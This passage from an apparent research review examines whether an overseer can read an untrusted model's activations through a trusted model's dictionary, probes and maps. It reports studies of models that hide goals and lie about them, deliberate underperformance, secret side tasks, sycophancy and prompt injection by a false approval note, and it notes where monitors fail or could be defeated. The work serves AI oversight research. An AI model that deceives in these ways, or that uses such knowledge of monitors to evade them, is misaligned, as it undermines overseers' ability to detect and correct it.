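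A long remainder can also mean that A's dictionary is incomplete. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with Google's general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. The clinical SAEs left smaller remainders, and more of what they left was nonlinear. The general-purpose SAEs left linear structure that their dictionaries could have included. On medical text, a general dictionary would therefore raise alarms about ordinary medical concepts. To check for this, the overseer can run A's dictionary on A's own activations for the same passage. If A also leaves an unusually long remainder, the dictionary is probably incomplete. If only B's remainder is unusually long, the cause may be an unfamiliar concept or a fault in the map.

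*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms of this general kind on six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. The detectors were trained only on safe examples, about 206,000 per model, then tested on whether they flagged harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks. One method grouped the safe examples into clusters, adapted the SAE slightly to each cluster and used the length of the remainder as the score. On the five larger models, its AUROC averaged 0.909, compared with about 0.986 for a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent on safe examples, the remainder method caught 45 to 72 percent of the unsafe ones, while the probe caught at least 90 percent.

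The detectors did worse when the unfamiliar text was harmless. The researchers added safe text from two sources the detectors had never seen and tested a related method, which measures how far an example's features lie from the centre of the nearest cluster. Its AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models. For three of them it was below 0.5, so the method tended to rate harmless examples as more suspicious than unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1 percent of the unsafe examples and 1 percent of the new harmless ones, raised the AUROC to at least 0.962.

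That repair requires examples of what the overseer wants to catch, and an overseer has none for an unknown concept. The experiment shows that unusual activations can be detected without examples of harm. It does not test concepts that the dictionary lacks, because it used each model's own SAE and familiar kinds of harmful content. A remainder alarm is best used to choose passages for closer study, and the overseer should expect most of them to be harmless.

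### Adding features and combining old ones

If the same kind of remainder keeps appearing, the overseer can add a feature for it. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) does this within one model. It freezes a general SAE, so the old features keep their meanings. It then trains a second SAE on the first one's errors in a new field and adds the two outputs. The same procedure could extend a transferred dictionary for B.

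This works as intended in the case of silence, where the remainder is $(0,0,3)$ and the new feature learns the direction of the third number. It does not repair a misreading. In that case the remainder is $(-1,0,2)$, so the new feature learns a mixture that means roughly "counterfeits, and less French than the dictionary indicated". Reconstruction improves, but the original feature still indicates French. To correct the reading, the overseer has to refit the down-map on text in which the two concepts occur separately.

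The new features also have no labels. As with the exclusive features of a crosscoder, someone has to study their examples and effects, which can be difficult even for experts. In the chess study, Schut and colleagues found their concepts hard to name without oversimplifying, and they suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. They could still teach the concepts by example, to people and to a weaker network. After 50 passes over a small set of positions, the weaker network did as well on a concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

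An overseer could try the same with A by training a copy of it on passages that activate an unexplained feature in B. If the copy learns to predict B's behaviour on new passages of that kind, the feature represents something A can be taught. Training would change the copy, so the overseer would need to repeat some of the checks that had established trust in A.

It may be possible to describe the new concept with old ones instead. Schut and colleagues fitted a graph of the relationships between AlphaZero's new concepts and labelled human ones, and linked one new concept to the amount of space White controls. For a dictionary, the equivalent is to approximate the new direction $v$ with a few labelled directions:

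$$v\approx\sum_{i\in S}c_i\,d_i,\qquad |S|\ \text{small}$$

The fit must be restricted to a few directions because a dictionary of 32,768 features in 768 dimensions can normally rebuild any direction exactly if it may use hundreds of them. Even ten features can mislead, since if all the directions were random, a combination of the best ten would still reach a cosine similarity of roughly 0.4 with a meaningless target. The overseer should therefore compare the fit with the fit for random directions, and test whether the combined description predicts when the new feature fires.

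Combinations can also narrow a concept down by requiring several features to fire at once. For example, "French", "law" and "numbers" together might pick out French legal citations. Zhang and colleagues prove that this cannot work exactly when examples of something else lie inside the region enclosed by straight lines between the concept's examples. No combination of ordinary features can then include the whole concept and leave those other examples out. In the case of silence, no combination of A's features helps, because none of them responds to B's third number.

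### Planting a concept in B

The most direct way to test these remedies is to give B a concept that A lacks. The overseer first confirms that a probe on A cannot detect the concept. The overseer then fine-tunes a copy of B until it uses the concept, and confirms with a probe that the concept is present in the copy's activations. Next, a second team, which does not know what the concept is, tries to find it using A's dictionary, the remainder alarm and any added features. Because the overseer knows the concept, the overseer can count how often each of the failures occurs.

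The test needs an unmodified copy of B that reads the same passages. Without one, the team might be detecting only that the passages are unusual, as happened when a dictionary retrained on sleeper-agent text produced suspicious features for a model with no planted behaviour. The test also needs a planted concept that A does have, to show that the method can succeed. The overseer should fit the map on general text without the planted concept, since in real use nobody would know which hidden concepts to include.

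Researchers have run parts of this test. The sleeper agent, the secret-word models and the artificial activations with 51 exclusive concepts per model all had known answers. But A has the concepts of hatred and of ordinary secret words, and artificial activations are much tidier than real ones. No one seems to have published the full test yet, in which A lacks the concept and the team reads B through A.

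A good result may not carry over to concepts that B developed gradually during training, because fine-tuning may store a planted concept along one strong direction that is easier to find. The overseer could vary how often the concept appears in the fine-tuning data and report the weakest version that the team still detects. The result would still apply only to a B that has not been trained to avoid detection, since a model optimised against a monitor may defeat it.

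## Does this tell an overseer more than the text does?

Even if A has every concept the overseer needs and the down-map maps all of them correctly, the reading could still be useless, because the overseer fits the map to predict A's activations on the same text. If the map did this perfectly on every text, the mapped activation would be the one A computes when it reads the text itself, and the overseer could get it by running A without B.

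Real maps are imperfect, so the reading from a probe $w$ on A has two parts:

$$T_\downarrow(h_B)\,w = h_A\,w + \big(T_\downarrow(h_B)-h_A\big)\,w$$

The overseer can get $h_A w$ by running A on the transcript, so anything the reading adds must be in the remaining part, which the regression minimizes as error.

Most of that error is noise. Suppose A's truthfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the map explains 60 percent of their variance, so the error has a standard deviation of about 0.63. Suppose also that the mapped score drops by 0.5 whenever B represents a statement as false and A does not. The overseer could subtract A's score from the mapped score and look for unusually low results, but with normally distributed errors the AUROC would be only 0.71. If the map explained 90 percent of the variance, the AUROC would be 0.87. This improvement depends on such statements being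 rare in the text used to fit the map. If they are common, the drop adds to the regression's error, and minimising that error tends to produce a map that removes the drop.

### Where extra information could come from

B may depart from the pattern in the fitting text, for example by recognising a falsehood that A would miss. As the previous section explained, the mapped reading may then match either B's judgement or A's mistake.

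B may also solve a problem that A cannot. If A still has a feature for "the answer is C", that feature could fire on B's mapped activations but not on A's own. The probe that Bakker and Louizos transferred from a small Llama model to a large one fits this pattern, since it predicted correct answers much better on the large model. But a capable text monitor (a language model that reads the transcript and scores it) might solve the problem too. The reading would then provide information missing from A's own activations, but nothing beyond what the monitor could get from the text.

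Some of B's states, such as a goal it learned in training and never mentions, may leave no trace in the text. No text monitor, however capable, can detect such a state from the transcript.

Finally, the overseer can train a probe on labels that describe B's behaviour, such as whether B changed its answer to please the user. These labels contain facts about B, but the overseer could use the same labels to train a probe on A's activations. In the Gemma experiment described earlier, a small model's features predicted a larger model's mistakes about as well as the larger model's own features did. Success with such labels therefore doesn't show that B's activations were needed.

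An overseer can learn things from B's activations that the text doesn't reveal, because two versions of B can process the same transcript and be in different states, and nothing in the transcript shows which version produced it. Someone who can run B could compute the activations from the text, but A and the text monitor are different models from B.

A reading can be worth having even if it adds no information beyond the text, because it takes so little computation. Once the overseer has folded the map into a probe, each reading is a single dot product, whereas a text monitor has to process the whole transcript. This is a good reason to use probes, but a weaker reason to use A's probes in particular, because a probe trained directly on B takes just as little computation to run.

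### Identical denials, one of them a lie

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that activations can reveal something the text does not in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the assistant states something it should know to be false, either from the conversation itself or from common knowledge. For example, the assistant might misreport the result of a tool it has just used.

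They then tested probes on fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B that each pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In one comparison, two versions both denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A text monitor has to give identical transcripts the same score, and so does a probe on A's own activations.

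Some hidden goals were harder to detect. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight fine-tuned versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that this version may not believe it has the goal when asked. Another version promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to users whom the system prompt identified as enterprise customers. The probe detected its lies to those users almost perfectly but flagged only 2 percent of its denials to free users. A probe may therefore miss a goal that is not active in the current conversation.

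A simpler method worked about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. These probabilities do not appear in the transcript either, but an overseer who can run B can get them without a dictionary, a map or a probe.

Probes have a smaller advantage over text monitors when the transcript shows the misbehaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents that secretly pursued a side task while doing ordinary work. The text monitors were given the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On one set of environments, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. On another, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger when the false-alarm rate was held to 1 percent. The best probe on the largest Qwen model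 then flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor built from Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

These results suggest how a mapped reading could detect a lie that A cannot detect from the text, although none of these probes reads B through A. Probes trained almost entirely on falsehoods that the text reveals also detected falsehoods that it does not, so the models may represent both in similar ways. A can detect falsehoods that the text reveals, and a down-map fitted on ordinary text can map B's direction for these falsehoods to A's. If B uses the same direction for a lie that the text doesn't reveal, the map should send that lie to A's direction too. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test this.

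### Reading the original run or a replay

An activation monitor may succeed because it reads what B computed while producing the behavior, or because B's activations conveniently summarize the text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these explanations by changing the run that the monitor reads.

The main task tests sycophancy. A model reads a forum post whose writer asks whether they were in the wrong, along with a hint about which answer the user prefers. It then gives a one-word answer without writing any reasoning. The researchers also ran the model without the hint. They kept only the cases where the model gave the hinted answer when it saw the hint, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. The answer doesn't reveal this, because it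 matches the hint in every case.

The monitor is the target model with a small set of added weights. These switch on only after the model has answered, so they can read the model's stored internal states but cannot change them. The monitor then answers the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?"

Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the original run and three others on replays through the same model. One replay paraphrased the post, another put the whole conversation into a single user message, and the third kept everything but added a system prompt saying that this was a replay. Every monitor had to predict the model's behaviour in the original run. The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs:

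| What the predictor uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replay with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replay as a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased replay | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Model's confidence in its original answer, no monitor | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
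| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original run beat the best replay by at most 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B the advantage was about 0.004, and the confidence interval included zero. The model's confidence, measured as the gap between the log-probabilities of its two answers, was also a strong predictor. This makes sense because a model that barely prefers the hinted answer has probably been swayed by the hint.

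The second task tests prompt injection, in which text from an outside source gives the model instructions. Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-12B retrieved a proposed code change and decided whether to accept it. The retrieved data included a false note saying a human had already approved the change. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without the note. Monitors of the original run again did better on average than monitors of the replays. But for Gemma, the model's confidence alone did slightly better than the trained monitor. Oldfield and colleagues suspect this was because they had much less data for Gemma.

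The original run mattered more in ambiguous cases. For about 13 to 17 percent of the sycophancy test examples, paraphrasing the post changed whether the hint had made a difference. All the methods did worse on these examples, and the confidence measure's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. The monitor of the original run did best for all four models, often by a comparatively large margin. These cases are probably borderline for the model, so the exact wording and the computation it produces can decide the outcome.

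In a further test, Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations or subtracted it, and trained monitors to distinguish the two cases. The monitors succeeded even though the text contained no clue, so this kind of monitor can read purely internal information. They also trained monitors on runs without a hint to predict whether a given hint would change the answer. The original run helped here too, so the advantage does not depend on observing the model while it follows a hint.

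This study bears on cross-model reading only indirectly, because every monitor is built from the target and every replay goes through it. A replay through B still uses B's knowledge and tendency to flatter. The small gap shows that an overseer with B and the transcript can recompute most of what a monitor needs, but it doesn't show that A could do the same from the text.

The gap is also small compared with the loss a map can cause. In the earlier transfer experiments, even the probes that transferred better, those for truthfulness and sentiment, lost about 9 percent of their above-chance AUROC. A loss of that size would reduce a score of 0.97 to about 0.93, a drop three times the largest advantage that Oldfield and colleagues found. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide. But if B's activations offered only the small advantage seen in the original run, translation could easily erase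 it.

### What descriptions add to the transcript

A verbalizer can look accurate merely because it recovers the text. To check for this, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave language models the original text and the same questions, without any activations, on their six sets of factual questions. Llama averaged 64 percent correct from the text alone, and so did a verbalizer trained on Llama's activations. For Ministral, the averages were 68 percent from the text and 61 percent from the activations. The scoring, if anything, favoured the verbalizers, because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and models that read the text tended to give longer replies.

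Ministral averaged about 8 percent when reading Llama's activations, compared with 68 percent when reading the text. An affine map into an untrained Ministral did about the same. These cross-model tests used a single layer, so better methods might recover more. On these questions, an overseer with Ministral would have done far better using the text alone.

Questions about facts in the text favour an overseer who reads the text. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead asked about the causes of a model's behaviour. An AI agent searched a model's answers to real prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

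A separate predictor then judged, without running the experiment, whether an edit would change the behaviour. One version had only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder for the target model. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the predictor based on Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with the tools. Predictors based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not benefit either, and the autoencoder's descriptions reduced Gemini's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.654.

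The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause in only 3 cases. Vaguer clues were more common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by just 0.001. In one case, Gemma copied the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", from an unrelated setting in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the setting would have no effect.

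This is strong evidence that current tools add little when the cause is in the prompt, but weaker evidence about hidden states, because the researchers chose behaviours that an edit to the prompt could explain. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find secrets planted by fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this success to the secrets showing up as content plainly out of place in the conversation.

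### The dispute over privileged access

If B's activations hold useful information that outsiders cannot get, we might expect B to predict or explain its own behaviour better than another model can. Researchers call this *privileged access*, and the results of recent studies conflict on whether models have it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found an advantage. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question with one or two details changed. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the explanation delivered:

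$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with the explanation}-\text{accuracy without it}}{1-\text{accuracy without it}}$$

They then replaced the explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations scored between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points higher on this measure in all five families tested. The reported gains imply that the predictors were wrong roughly 30 percent of the time without an explanation. At that rate, the advantage is about one more correct prediction in a hundred. Some of it may come from reasoning that the model wrote before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason this way, still had a 1.7-point advantage.

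Karvonen and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect themselves and each other, using 23,944 examples each time, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also trained models to answer questions about behaviour, including how often a given edit would change an answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but when Qwen3-8B was paired with GPT-OSS-20B, the models had an advantage in predicting themselves.

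In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using either the target's own activations on the question or another model's. On the full test sets, the other model's activations generally worked about as well. But on about 80 percent of factual questions, the two models were either both right or both wrong, so a probe that predicted only the other model's success would also look good at predicting the target's.

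When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a probe on the target's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent over one on the other model's for factual questions, and none for mathematics. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that the probe detects whether the target has recalled a fact. These questions handicap the probe on the other model, because anything it has learned about that model's success predicts the opposite result for the target. The 5 percent is therefore not an estimate of the typical benefit of access to the target.

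| Study | What the outside model has | What the study measures | Advantage of the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | The question and the target's answer | How much an explanation helps others predict the target | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | As many training examples about the target as the target has | Predictions of whether a prompt edit changes behaviour | None |
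| Zeng and colleagues | Training on the same type of question | Predictions of how often an edit changes the answer | Not consistent |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Its own activations, with labels from the target | Predictions of whether the target answers correctly | About 5 percent on factual questions where the models disagree, none in mathematics |

Much of the conflict probably comes from how much information the outside model has about the target. Mayne and colleagues gave it a single answer to explain, so the target had more information about its own habits than the outside model did. An outside model can learn those habits from thousands of training examples. The studies also use different measures, and a model could write a useful explanation of its decision yet answer yes-or-no questions about itself no better than an outside model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged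 access may also be fragile, or may emerge only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when the behaviours are varied. Li, Guo and colleagues did find an advantage with the same two models on the narrower task of predicting the effect of planted hints.

For common behaviours, then, an overseer could train A on records of what B does and may not need B's activations. That isn't possible for a kind of deception that B has never been caught in, because there are no records of it. B's own explanations would be a poor substitute, since an untrusted model can write false ones. Even when models had no apparent reason to mislead, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

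### The test for a cross-model monitor

To find out whether reading B through A adds anything, an overseer should score the same transcripts separately with A's probe on B's mapped activations, A's probe on A's own activations, a text-only monitor, and a probe trained directly on B. The labels should describe what B did or believed, not just what the text says.

| Comparison | What a clear difference would show |
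|---|---|
| Mapped activations beat A's own | The map carries something from B that A doesn't compute from the text |
| Mapped activations beat the text-only monitor | The reading adds to what the best available reader can get from the transcript |
| The direct probe beats mapped activations | The map or A's probe misses information that B's activations contain |
| The direct probe beats the text-only monitor | B's activations contain something useful that the text monitor misses |

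The comparisons are fair only if all four methods have similar access to labels. If the direct probe learns from examples of B's behaviour, the overseer should also train versions of the other three on those examples. A separate test should use only labels from A, because an overseer would most want to borrow A's probe when those are the only labels available. The text monitor should be the most capable one the overseer can practically run, since beating a weak monitor would prove little.

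The choice of transcripts matters as much as the choice of methods. Pairs with identical text, like the denials, are ideal because A's own activations and the text-only monitor must score exactly 0.5 on them. Any higher score from the mapped activations must come from B. The overseer should fit the map on general text with an unmodified version of B, so that the map cannot learn the difference between the two versions. For more ordinary behaviour, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest using inputs to which the reader and the target respond differently, and checking whether the target's activations change the reader's answer. The overseer should also report results on the full test set, because selecting disagreements puts A at a disadvantage.

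Even if the mapped reading doesn't outperform a text monitor on its own, it could still be useful to an overseer if adding its score improves the monitor's predictions, particularly at a low false-alarm rate. If nothing improves, injecting a known vector into B, as Oldfield and colleagues did, would show whether the map and probe can detect any purely internal change. The test also has to be large enough to reveal a small gain. With roughly 1,000 test examples in each of five reshuffled runs, Oldfield and colleagues could measure differences from the best replays to within about 0.005 to 0.008, so a much smaller test could easily miss an advantage of 0.01.
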